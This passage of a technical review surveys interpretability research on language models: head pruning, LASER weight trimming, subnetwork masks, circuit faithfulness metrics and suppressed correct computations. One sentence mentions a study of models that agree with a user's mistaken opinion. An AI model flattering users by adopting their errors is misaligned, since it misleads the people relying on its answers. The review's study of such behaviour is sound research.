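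The effect of removing a head depends on how the model's three heads share these coefficients. The training objective depends only on the totals, so it doesn't determine the split. If each head supplied a third of every coefficient, removing one would cut task A's error only to 5/9, because it would also remove a third of the useful signal from *V*.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, leads to a much less even split. A head's share of a coefficient is roughly the product of four trained numbers, and each grows at a rate set by the product of the other three. When all four start close to zero, they grow very slowly at first and then suddenly fast. For each coefficient, one head's share grows quickly first and makes up nearly all of the total. By then the error that drives the growth has gone, so the numbers in the other two heads barely change. If the starting values have typical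 size *α*, those two heads' shares remain of order *α*⁴.

Suppose one head carries only the compromise coefficient for *U*. Removing it changes the coefficients from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1). Task A's error drops from 1 to 0, but task B's rises from 1 to 4, so the combined error rises from 2 to 4. The head is therefore worth keeping for the two tasks together, even though it hurts task A.

Each coefficient ends up in a random head, independently of the others. *V* and *W* each have a 2/3 probability of landing in a different head from *U*, so *U* is alone in its head with probability 4/9. The theorem gives this figure as a lower bound. Task A doesn't use *W*, so its error disappears as long as *U* and *V* are in different heads, which happens with probability 2/3. If *W* is also in the removed head, task B loses more and its error rises to 5.

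The proof needs strong assumptions. The model has one layer, receives the three features ready-made and can't mix them. The starting values are tiny, the data has no noise, and every training step uses the exact average error over all possible inputs. The most important restriction may be that the model has to treat *U* the same way on both tasks. The input reveals the task, since task B always has a zero in second place, but the model only adds fixed multiples of the features, so it can't use that clue. A language model can often tell arithmetic from reading comprehension and could learn to use a feature in only one of them.

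Nguyen and colleagues present the theorem as one way that a removal can help, and they don't claim that it explains the gains in their language models. If SmolLM3's arithmetic gain has the cause the theorem describes, removing those heads should make the model measurably worse at something else it was trained to do.

### Heads that serve another language or another source

Older work on multilingual models offers some evidence of what that other task is. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) studied XLM-R, a model trained on text in many languages, after further training on English examples of a task. One task, tested in 15 languages, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that heads specialized for one language add noise in others.

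To measure a head's effect, Held and Yang switched it on and off with many random sets of the other heads active, and averaged the change in accuracy. This average is the head's Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. It accounts for effects of combinations that testing heads one at a time would miss, but the estimates took several days on a single graphics processor. For each language, they used 512 development examples and removed only the heads whose value was negative by a clear statistical margin, which were between four and nine of the model's 144 heads.

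Accuracy on separate test sentences rose by an average of 1.59 points. The gain was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 languages and largest in Chinese, at 3.78 points. Removing the same number of random heads usually lowered accuracy. One head, the fifth in layer six, had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages, as one would expect from interference. Yet removing the heads that were harmful in English, including this one, only lowered Swahili accuracy from 63.4% to 63.3%.

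The study's headline result, a relative improvement of 24.7%, comes from labeling parts of speech in Chinese. Removing 18 heads, the most for any language, raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so around two-fifths of the gain did not require choosing the heads carefully. The method found no harmful heads for 7 of the 13 languages tested on this task.

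Sometimes the competition is between what a model remembers and what the prompt says. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome," and then asked for the capital. They used only questions that the models could answer correctly without the false statement. Some heads in the later layers supported the remembered answer, and others supported the one in the prompt.

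Zeroing heads that worked against the remembered answer raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models. Zeroing heads that worked against the text raised the share of text-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Zeroing heads chosen on questions about capitals also shifted answers about official languages, countries and continents, although often by less. In GPT-2 XL, the share of remembered answers rose from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals but only from 37.2% to 50.9% for countries.

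These experiments are stronger evidence of suppression than the benchmark gains are, because the right answer was demonstrably in the models' memory. They also show that a head can be harmful or useful depending on whether the text or the model's memory is more reliable. If the text corrects an outdated memory, removing the heads that use the text would make the answer worse. Jin and colleagues did not measure how removing heads affected the models' other abilities.

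### Trimming weight matrices

Removals can help below the level of whole heads too. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, worked mostly on MLP layers. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, with *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ …

LASER keeps the strongest terms of one matrix and deletes the rest, sometimes well over 90% of them. The researchers used 20% of each dataset to choose the layer, the type of matrix and how much to trim, and reported results on the other 80%. On a set of factual completions, trimming a single matrix raised the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, from 13.1% to 24.0%. Most of the facts it recovered appear rarely in the training data.

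Before trimming, GPT-J often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". To find out what the deleted weak terms contained, Sharma and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from those terms alone. The model then gave either common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. Their hypothesis, which fits the evidence, is that the strong and weak terms hold conflicting answers and that combining them produces a common word. They don't know why training would store wrong answers in the weak terms.

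The gains varied a lot between datasets. GPT-J's accuracy went from 19.6% to 19.5% on one set of harder questions, and from 70.9% to 97.5% on guessing a person's gender from a short biography. On the biographies, its loss got worse, from 3.86 to 4.20. A likely explanation is that the model could already distinguish the biographies but predicted one label too often, and that trimming corrected this bias. Trimming also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 4.8 to as much as 5.0.

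### Competing circuits in a code model

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation for gains from removing heads. They studied code completion in StarCoder2, a family of models trained on source code. They sorted each head's attention patterns into groups and trained a classifier to predict from these groups whether the model's next piece of Java code would be correct. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. They then zeroed the heads that had most influenced the classifier's predictions.

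Each test used 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. In the best case, where the largest model predicted the end of a line, removing heads corrected 271 more completions than it made wrong. This net gain is well beyond chance and accounts for the study's reported improvement of 13.6 points.

The figure applies only to a sample in which half the answers start out wrong. If a model's normal accuracy is *p*, and the removal fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and breaks a share *d* of its right ones, accuracy changes by

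(1 − *p*)*f* − *pd*.

Suppose the net 271 came from fixing 400 wrong answers and breaking 129 right ones, so that *f* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.129. At these rates, removing the heads would raise accuracy by 13.6 points for a model that starts at 50%, but lower it by 7.6 points for one that starts at 90%.

Katzy and colleagues believe that several circuits in a model compete to produce the answer, and that removing a few heads settles the competition. As evidence, they point out that accuracy suddenly collapsed after a few hundred removals, as if the last working circuit had broken, whereas removing random heads caused a gradual decline. But accuracy would also collapse suddenly if the classifier had picked out heads that the model needs for almost everything. It is also unclear why accuracy rose whether they removed heads the classifier associated with right answers or heads it associated with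 wrong ones.

The experiments measured only whether the predicted token changed. They didn't trace the competing circuits or check whether a second circuit produced the corrected answers, and Katzy and colleagues say the idea needs more research.

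## Subnetworks and circuits that score above the whole model

Researchers can also decide separately for every weight whether to keep it, which gives them much finer control than removing three attention heads. The subnetworks they find this way sometimes score much higher than the whole model. In one experiment, models that failed on every sentence of a certain type contained subnetworks that got 57% of them right on average. But choosing individual weights can also put far more information into the network than choosing three heads can, so it is harder to tell whether the search found an ability the model already had or created a new one.

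### How to train a mask

Trying every mask is impossible, because just 50 weights allow more than a quadrillion combinations. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, use gradient descent instead. The network's trained weights stay frozen, and each weight gets a switch *z*ᵢ that multiplies it. Training adjusts only the switches. (It also adjusts a small classifier on top of the network, if the task needs one.)

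Gradient descent works by small changes, so it can't flip a switch straight from on to off. During training, each switch can therefore take any value from 0 to 1, and an adjustable number *θ*ᵢ controls how likely it is to be on. At every step, the method draws a random number *U*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes

*s*ᵢ = *σ*([log(*U*ᵢ / (1 − *U*ᵢ)) + *θ*ᵢ] / *β*)

*z*ᵢ = min(1, max(0, 1.2*s*ᵢ − 0.1)),

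where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how sharply it does so. The second line stretches that range slightly at both ends and cuts off the excess. Any *s*ᵢ below about 0.08 gives a switch that is fully off, and any above about 0.92 gives one that is fully on. The search then minimizes

(average loss on the task) + *λ* · (expected share of switches that are not fully off).

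The first term raises *θ*ᵢ for weights that help with the task, and the second lowers it for every weight. A larger *λ* gives a smaller subnetwork. After training, a threshold turns every switch fully on or off. Cao and colleagues call the method subnetwork probing because they designed it to find out what a model has already learned.

### A familiar phrase in a new place

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) applied this method to compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words and structures. They trained small transformers from scratch on 80,000 artificial English sentences, so earlier training could not have included the structures being tested. The two tasks were translation into Japanese and semantic parsing, which converts a sentence into a logical formula for its meaning.

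In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table." In the new sentences, such phrases described either the indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", or the subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup." For each task and each new position, Kumon and Yanaka trained a mask on some of the new sentences and tested the subnetwork on others. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct output exactly. The table gives averages over three runs.

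| Task | What the phrase describes | Whole model | Subnetwork | Subnetwork on familiar structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% | 99.8% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% | 96.5% |
| Parsing | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| Parsing | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% | 98.3% |

The whole models scored 99.9% and 99.8% on familiar structures, so the masks lowered those scores by at most 5.5 points. The results for indirect objects were fairly stable across runs. Those for subjects were much less stable, and the 57.0% has a spread of ±18.8 points.

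### What the better subnetworks relied on

A subnetwork can score high on new sentences without following the rules of grammar. To check whether subnetworks follow these rules, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from the activations with LEACE, which changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from predicting a chosen concept from them better than by always giving the same answer.

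Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced the accuracy of the indirect-object subnetworks to almost zero, so they depend on grammar. But erasing only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects reduced accuracy much less, although a subnetwork that used the general rule should have failed without that information too. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetworks partly used a non-compositional method, which gets these sentences right without representing the structure that makes them new, but they did not identify the method. In translation, the models learned this method within the first 200 of 500 passes through the training data, while the part that depends on grammar kept improving.

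The paper reports that erasing grammatical information hurt parsing less than translation, but concludes that parsing depended more on grammar. The smaller drop suggests the opposite, so it is unclear which task depended on grammar more.

More surprisingly, erasing information about phrases that describe direct objects, the only kind in the training data, considerably raised the subnetworks' accuracy on phrases that describe subjects, especially in parsing. Kumon and Yanaka attribute this gain to the subnetworks having overfitted to direct objects. It is the study's best evidence of interference, because LEACE was fitted to labels for grammatical structure, not to correct parses, and so had little opportunity to teach the task. However, mask training had already altered these subnetworks.

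### Where the ability came from

Earlier work had found better subnetworks in models that rely on a shortcut. For example, if nearly every photo of a cow in a training set also shows grass, a classifier may learn to rely on the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) showed that models with this kind of bias still contain subnetworks without it. The paper proposed the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, that a full network contains a subnetwork that does better on data unlike the training data. A follow-up, *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022), found that examples that go against the bias, like the few cows on sand, are important for finding such subnetworks.

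The main objection is that a search that needs examples showing the right answer where the shortcut fails may be learning the task from those examples. Kumon and Yanaka tested their masks on separate sentences, which rules out memorizing individual answers. But they trained the masks on correct translations and parses of exactly the structures that the original models had never seen.

A mask can store a lot of information from its training. Kumon and Yanaka's masks kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights in each layer, and at those rates each keep-or-drop choice can carry about 0.9 to 1 bit. That is around 900,000 bits per million weights, compared with about 27 bits to choose three heads.

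Masks can even produce capable subnetworks from networks that no one has trained. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) found subnetworks with good accuracy in networks whose weights were still at their random starting values. Such a subnetwork is called a strong lottery ticket. (The original lottery ticket hypothesis makes the weaker claim that some subnetworks would do well if researchers trained them in isolation.)

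A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose an input reaches the output through five parallel connections with random weights of 0.8, −0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, and the task needs a total weight of 0.5. Keeping only the first three connections gives exactly 0.5. Each extra connection doubles the number of combinations, so a moderately larger random network can match a target much more precisely.

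In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) note that mathematicians have proved that large enough random networks contain strong tickets (subnetworks that perform well without any training of their weights). The remaining difficulty, they write, is finding them. The researchers trained masks on 5,000 pictures of clothing in ten categories. The best subnetwork of an untrained network classified 82.7% of test pictures correctly, while random masks scored around 9%, which is about chance.

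Mask training also works for translation. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) trained masks for a transformer with random weights. On a German-to-English test, a subnetwork with half the weights scored 29.45 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a fully trained transformer scored 34.66. The gap was wider on a larger English-to-German dataset, where the subnetwork scored 17.29 and the trained transformer 27.51. The random transformer could not translate before the search, so mask training must have supplied the ability.

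### How much a mask can learn

Kumon and Yanaka reply that subnetwork probing has low complexity, meaning that the mask itself learns little of the task. They rely on experiments in which Cao and colleagues compared masks with fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Cao and colleagues tested both methods on BERT, an older language model, in three conditions: with its trained weights, with every layer after the word embeddings reset to random values, and with the embeddings reset too.

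| Task | Method | Trained model | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | Fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Grammatical relations | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical relations | Fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names of people and places | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names of people and places | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

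On the trained model, the mask identified grammatical relations almost as well as fine-tuning did, but it did far worse on a fully random model. Most of its accuracy therefore depended on what BERT had already learned. The part-of-speech results are less informative, because a word's embedding is often enough to identify its part of speech.

These masks were much coarser than Kumon and Yanaka's, however. They had one switch per neuron, about 55,000 in total, whereas one switch per weight would have meant about 42 million. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that used masks over individual weights as an alternative to fine-tuning. So their results support the reply for coarse masks but provide little evidence about fine ones.

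Kumon and Yanaka's data offer some evidence that masks depend on what the model has already learned. Mask training reached only 12.4% on parsing sentences with the phrase on the subject, which suggests that it can't teach just any task from examples. When Kumon and Yanaka trained masks on earlier versions of each translation model, later versions yielded better subnetworks, even though the whole model's accuracy on the new sentences hardly changed. Training was adding something useful to the weights, although it may only have made them easier for a mask to adapt to the task.

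A few controls would help to settle the question:

- Train the same kind of mask, on the same sentences, over an untrained copy of the model. If that subnetwork also does well, the original result says little about what the model had learned.
- Train a mask to give consistently wrong answers, such as translations that attach the phrase to the wrong noun. A mask that only uncovers existing abilities should find this much harder than giving the right ones.
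- Test the mask for indirect objects on sentences about subjects, and the reverse. If the model's fixation on direct objects was blocking a general ability, removing it for one position should help with the other. The published results leave these combinations blank.
- Use far fewer switches. On BERT, Cao and colleagues' method could still identify parts of speech and grammatical relations with high accuracy when it had just 72 switches, one for each weight matrix.

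The second control adapts an idea from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which trained probes to predict both real and arbitrary labels. In one setting, a small neural probe identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy but also reached 92.8% on the arbitrary labels. Most of its success could therefore have come from the probe's own learning.

Until someone runs these controls, the results for indirect objects are more convincing than those for subjects. The whole models already got about half of the indirect-object sentences right, so they must have had some way of handling them that they used inconsistently. They got essentially none of the subject sentences right, so those results can't distinguish a mask that released an existing ability from one that built a new one.

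### Masks trained to copy the model

The objection is weaker if the mask is trained without the right answers. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained masks to reproduce the whole model's predictions, whether right or wrong. They masked entire attention heads and MLP layers rather than individual weights, partly because masking individual weights can produce subnetworks that behave completely differently from the original model.

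One study examined a BERT model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often answer yes if the two sentences share most of their words. The study tested the model on sentence pairs designed to expose this shortcut. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor", although both sentences use the same words.

Twelve subnetworks, each made by masking half the model's components, scored within three points of the whole model on ordinary examples, but their scores on the trick questions varied widely. One scored 50.2% on sentences with "if", where the whole model scored 33.0%, but only 19.5% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, where the whole model scored 86.7%. Someone who looked only at the "if" sentences might have concluded that the rest of the network was suppressing an ability. No subnetwork with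 more than 30% of the components removed generalized as well overall as the whole model.

Nine heads appeared in all of these subnetworks, and in even smaller ones that relied almost entirely on the shortcut. Several of the nine attend to words that the two sentences share. Removing one of them, head 0 in layer 4, cut accuracy on swapped sentences from 86.7% to 45.4%, and removing it with two others cut accuracy to 3.6%. Accuracy should have risen if these heads were suppressing a better method. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model learned to generalize by adding heads that build on the output of the shortcut heads. Consistent with this, the smallest subnetwork that could match the model on trick questions grew as the model learned to answer them.

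Removing one of the nine, head 11 in layer 8, did raise accuracy on all four types of trick question the study focused on, by between 0.7 and 4.6 points, but lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by 2.3 points. The head may have been interfering with the rest of the model, but a general shift towards "no" would have the same effect, because the right answer to all of these trick questions is that the second sentence does not follow from the first.

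This study is consistent with Kumon and Yanaka's. Training a mask to copy a model doesn't favor subnetworks that outperform the model, and switches for whole heads can't separate useful weights from harmful ones in the same head. But Bhaskar and colleagues' results show that components that carry out a shortcut may also be necessary for the better method.

### Circuits that score above 100%

Circuits can outscore the whole model too, and here the explanation is often simple arithmetic. A common formula for faithfulness is

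*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(whole) − *m*(empty)),

where *m* is a score such as the right answer's lead in logits over a wrong one. The empty model has every component ablated. Subtracting its score removes any preference that the model would have without information about the particular input. A circuit that does no better than the empty model gets 0, and one that matches the whole model gets 1, or 100%.

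Suppose the empty model gives the right answer a lead of 0, some parts of the network add 5 to that lead, and others subtract 3. The whole model's lead is then 2. The table shows what different circuits would score if the contributions simply add up.

| What the circuit contains | Lead | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All parts | 5 − 3 = 2 | 100% |
| All supporting parts, no opposing parts | 5 | 250% |
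| Supporting parts worth 2, no opposing parts | 2 | 100% |
| All opposing parts, no supporting parts | −3 | −150% |

The circuit that scores 250% leaves out everything that lowers the lead. It favors the right answer more strongly than the model does, but it is a worse account of the model, whose lead of 2 depends on both the parts that raise it and the parts that lower it. A circuit is complete if it includes everything that affects the task, in either direction. Even a score of exactly 100% does not guarantee completeness. The circuit in the third row has that score but omits supporting parts worth 3 and opposing parts worth 3. Removing all of these parts together would not change the lead, much like removing Pythia's writers and cancellers together.

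The 250% circuit has not released a hidden ability either, because the whole model already gave the right answer. Suppose instead that the supporting parts add 3 to the right answer's lead and the opposing parts subtract 5. The whole model's lead is then −2, so it gets the answer wrong, while the supporting parts alone would get it right with a lead of 3. Suppression would look like this, but the circuit's faithfulness is 3 / −2, or −150%. If the empty model has no preference, a score above 100% on a single question always means that the circuit and the whole model favor the same answer.

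Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, give a similar reason for scores above 100%: a circuit may fail to reproduce the balance between helpful and harmful heads. The search itself can cause this, because one step of their algorithm drops any head whose removal raises the circuit's score, which would tend to remove negative heads. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) avoid the problem by ranking connections by the size of their effect, regardless of direction. They point out that keeping only the connections with the most positive effects would give a circuit that performs better but leaves out parts that matter because they lower performance.

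Even a search that considers both directions can miss too many opposing parts. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. A comma following "After the politician signed the bill" would mean that the politician signed the bill, whereas "was" would make the bill the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller looked for sparse autoencoder features in the small model Pythia-70M that affect its preference between these two continuations. A circuit of the 65 features with the largest effects had a faithfulness of 3.48.

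The score measures how strongly the model leans towards one of two possible continuations, not its accuracy, so the circuit did not necessarily understand the sentences three and a half times as well. Hanna and Mueller believe that the circuit lacked many important features that favour the other continuation. When they lowered the threshold for including a feature, faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, and came close only with many hundreds of features. A circuit for another type of garden-path sentence had 155 features and a faithfulness of only 0.20, so selecting the strongest features can also leave out most of the effect.

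The averaging method may partly explain the faithfulness score of 3.48. The formula computes faithfulness for each sentence and then takes the mean, which gives great weight to sentences on which the whole model has almost no preference. Suppose the empty model scores 0, the whole model scores 4 on one sentence and 0.2 on another, and the circuit scores 4 and 1.2. The two ratios are 1 and 6, with a mean of 3.5. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's total would give 1.24.

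The missing features matter because Hanna and Mueller wanted to know whether the model considers one reading at a time or both. They found that features for both readings were active on the same ambiguous sentences. A circuit that kept only the features for one reading could have scored very high and still led them to the wrong answer. The features they did find still influenced the model. Turning up features that detect subjects and turning off those that detect objects, along with a similar change to features that detect the ends of clauses, reversed the model's preference, while changing the same number of random features did not.

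### Separating performance from fidelity

A single faithfulness score mixes two goals, finding the parts that help with a task and reproducing what the whole model does. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) separate them in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits. For each method, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness *F* against the share of connections *k*. They then calculate two areas:

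CPR = ∫ *F*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *F*(*k*)| d*k*.

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. The next table shows roughly what three imaginary methods would score if each method's circuits had the same faithfulness at nearly every size.

| Faithfulness of the circuits | CPR | CMD |
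|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The method with a faithfulness of 2.5 ranks first on performance by a wide margin and last on fidelity. It would work well for finding everything that supports an answer but poorly for explaining why the model isn't more confident in that answer.

The two measures also rank real methods differently. One method in the benchmark trains a mask to keep the circuit's behavior close to the whole model's. Mueller and colleagues ran it in two models on the names task from the earlier section on attention heads. Its CMD was 0.03 in both, near the best scores of 0.02 and 0.01, while random circuits scored more than 0.7. The method was less competitive on CPR, as expected, since its training rewards matching the model rather than outscoring it.

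How well the best methods reproduce a model depends heavily on the task. On the names task and on arithmetic, the lowest CMD was 0.02 or less in every model tested, but on the harder of two sets of school science questions, it was 0.18. The benchmark mostly uses tasks that its models do well, because Mueller and colleagues consider a circuit meaningful only if the model can perform the task. To find suppressed abilities, researchers would have to look for circuits that do well on questions the whole model gets wrong.

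## Correct computations that lose to a competing one

A model can compute the right answer and still give a wrong one because another part of the network supports the wrong one more strongly. Suppose one route through the network works out a sum correctly and adds 4 to the right answer's logit, while another route reacts to a familiar-looking question and adds 5 to a wrong answer's logit. The model gives the wrong answer, although nothing has lowered the right answer's logit. This competition differs from a specific block, in which a component acts against the right answer itself. Removing the responsible component helps in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

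A misleading prompt can set up such a competition. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models worked examples that disagreed about the rule to follow. The models encoded both the correct rule and the corrupted one in their middle layers and settled on one only in the late layers. But a misleading prompt can also change the computation itself. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) studied models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The model developed a clear preference for the right answer from around layer 16 when the prompt didn't include the opinion, but that preference never formed when it did, so there was no finished answer to suppress.

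### Correlations against experiments

If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, people who take more of it may do worse on average even though the drug helps. An experiment that assigned doses at random would reveal the benefit. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small transformers on artificial worlds with this kind of misleading correlation, a version of Simpson's paradox. In each test world, a hidden factor makes *Y* tend to be lower when *X* is higher, even though raising *X* raises *Y*.

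The prompt lists a few records from the world, followed by a question about what *Y* would be if someone set *X* to a given value. Some records are observations and others are results of experiments on *X*. Xun asked about five values of *X*, fitted a line through the model's answers, and divided its slope by the true slope. A score of 1 means the slope is right, 0 means the answers don't change with *X*, and a negative score means they move in the wrong direction as *X* changes. The table shows results in 50 worlds for three models, each trained on prompts with different records.

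| Records in the prompts | Right direction | Nearly flat | Reversed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.09 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 | 0.42 |

Because the records are noisy, even a perfect reader of the experiments would reverse about 9% of the worlds, so the four reversals in the last row are no more than expected. The first row provides little evidence about suppression, because that model had no experimental results to use.

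The second model did have them. When Xun deleted the observations from its prompts, it got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds, with an average score of 0.56. Doubling the number of experiments while leaving the observations in place did not help. In a larger test on 37 worlds, the model was right in 31 with one observation in the prompt, 22 with two and 17 with four. In another test on 33 worlds, replacing the numbers in the observations with zeros raised the number of worlds it got right from 16 to 25, so the content of the observations does harm, not just the space they take up.

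This habit was useful during training because correlations give the right answer for most pairs of variables in these worlds. But a habit that helps overall can hurt in particular cases, as in the theorem about a tiny model trained on two conflicting tasks. Xun concludes that the ability is in the weights and that the context suppresses it.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the gain is that the model had learned to assume that raising *X* raises *Y*, which was true in every training world and in all 50 test worlds. Such a model would get the direction right without reading the experiments, as long as no observations pointed the other way. Xun found this assumption in another test, on worlds adapted from a causal reasoning benchmark, where the mixed-evidence model reversed 25 of the 27 negative effects. After both models were retrained with effects in random directions, the experiments-only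 model scored 0.74 but the mixed-evidence model scored only −0.06. Deleting the observations may therefore have let the model use a default guess about direction, along with some ability to judge the size of an effect.

In a follow-up, *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), Xun tried to release the ability without deleting anything from the prompt. Xun first ran the model with the observations zeroed, then copied the activations at their positions in two layers into the normal run. In the 48 of 608 worlds that were suitable, this reproduced 89% of the change that zeroing the observations produces. This is not very surprising, because later layers then receive much the same input as if the observations had been zeroed.

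The next step was to add a direction, the difference between the average activations in the two runs. Xun fitted the model's predicted effects in 50 worlds to the line

predicted effect = *a* · true effect + *b*,

where a perfect model would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The goal was to bring *b* down to 0.08.

| Strength of the added direction | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.824 | 0.382 |
| Half | 0.677 | 0.311 |
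| Full | 0.572 | 0.264 |

Adding the direction at full strength reduced both numbers by about 31%. It seems to have shrunk all the model's answers towards zero without correcting them. The starting values also closely match those from the earlier benchmark test, including 25 reversals among 27 negative effects. If these are the same worlds, *b* mostly measures the assumption that effects are positive, and the added direction targeted a different fault. A detector meant to apply the correction only where necessary also failed. It fired in none of the 2,400 responses that needed correction and in about 7% of those that did not.

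These experiments show competition between two kinds of evidence, and the harm grows with the number of observations. They do not show a specific blocking mechanism, and a search for a small group of responsible components found none that clearly outperformed random ones. It also remains unclear how much ability the mixed-evidence model had to begin with.

Researchers can also locate a decision in much larger models without being able to change it reliably. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) examines wrong plus and minus signs in otherwise correct mathematics. In Qwen2.5-72B, two late layers push towards a minus whichever sign is right, and a layer between them counteracts this when the model writes a plus. Errors occur when nothing counteracts the minus strongly enough. Subtracting a single direction flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in calculus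 problems in Llama-3.3-70B, but almost none in Phi-4, where about 15 layers contribute to the sign. The same subtraction also turned correct minus signs into wrong ones, so flipping an error is not evidence that the model had computed the right sign.

### Memorized exceptions

Wrong training labels make a cleaner test, because the researchers choose which answers the model must get wrong. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers. They gave 5% of the sums a random answer in which every digit was wrong. By the end of training, the model reproduced these wrong answers almost perfectly and also added new numbers almost perfectly.

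Early in training, the model answered even the mislabeled sums correctly, although it had never seen their correct answers. It later memorized the wrong answers. To find out whether the correct calculation survived, Du and colleagues applied the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. On the mislabeled sums, layer 2 gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. One layer later, at the end of the network, the model gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorized one about 100%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time, so layer 2 contains part of the correct sum.

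The memorized answers also depend on the general method. A second task asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require first working out who the mentor is. When the researchers erased information about the mentor from the activations, the model got worse at giving the memorized wrong answers, even though it could recall those without this step. The drop was larger for correct answers to new questions.

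One exception the network memorized was 3536 + 4028, which had the training label 6108 instead of the correct answer, 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this exception normally responds to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation on this sum fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards, while its overall pattern of responses stayed much the same. Restoring the MLP neurons' pre-memorization activations sharply weakened the memorized answers but barely affected other sums.

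That is only a weak version of the release test, because the restored activations came from a model that already produced the right answers. Even so, this case is the closest in this section to a specific block, because training lowered the activation of a neuron that normally supports the right answer, on one input whose label contradicted that answer.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, raised the share of wrong labels to 80%. Their networks had a single hidden layer and learned addition on a clock with 113 hours. In a known solution to this problem, each neuron turns the inputs *a* and *b* into waves,

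cos *A* and cos *B*, with *A* = 2π*ωa*/113 + *φ*ₐ and *B* = 2π*ωb*/113 + *φ*ᵦ,

then adds the waves and squares the result. Squaring produces the term

2 cos *A* cos *B* = cos(*A* + *B*) + cos(*A* − *B*),

and the first part depends only on *a* + *b*. The neuron then scores every possible answer *c* with a third wave of the same frequency *ω*, whose phase is *φ*. If *φ* = *φ*ₐ + *φ*ᵦ, this part gives its highest score to the right answer. The unwanted terms cancel out over many neurons with different phases.

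The trained networks used a different function from squaring, but their neurons followed similar waves with added irregularities. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, the networks solved new problems almost perfectly, even though 80% of the training labels were wrong. The discarded parts mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

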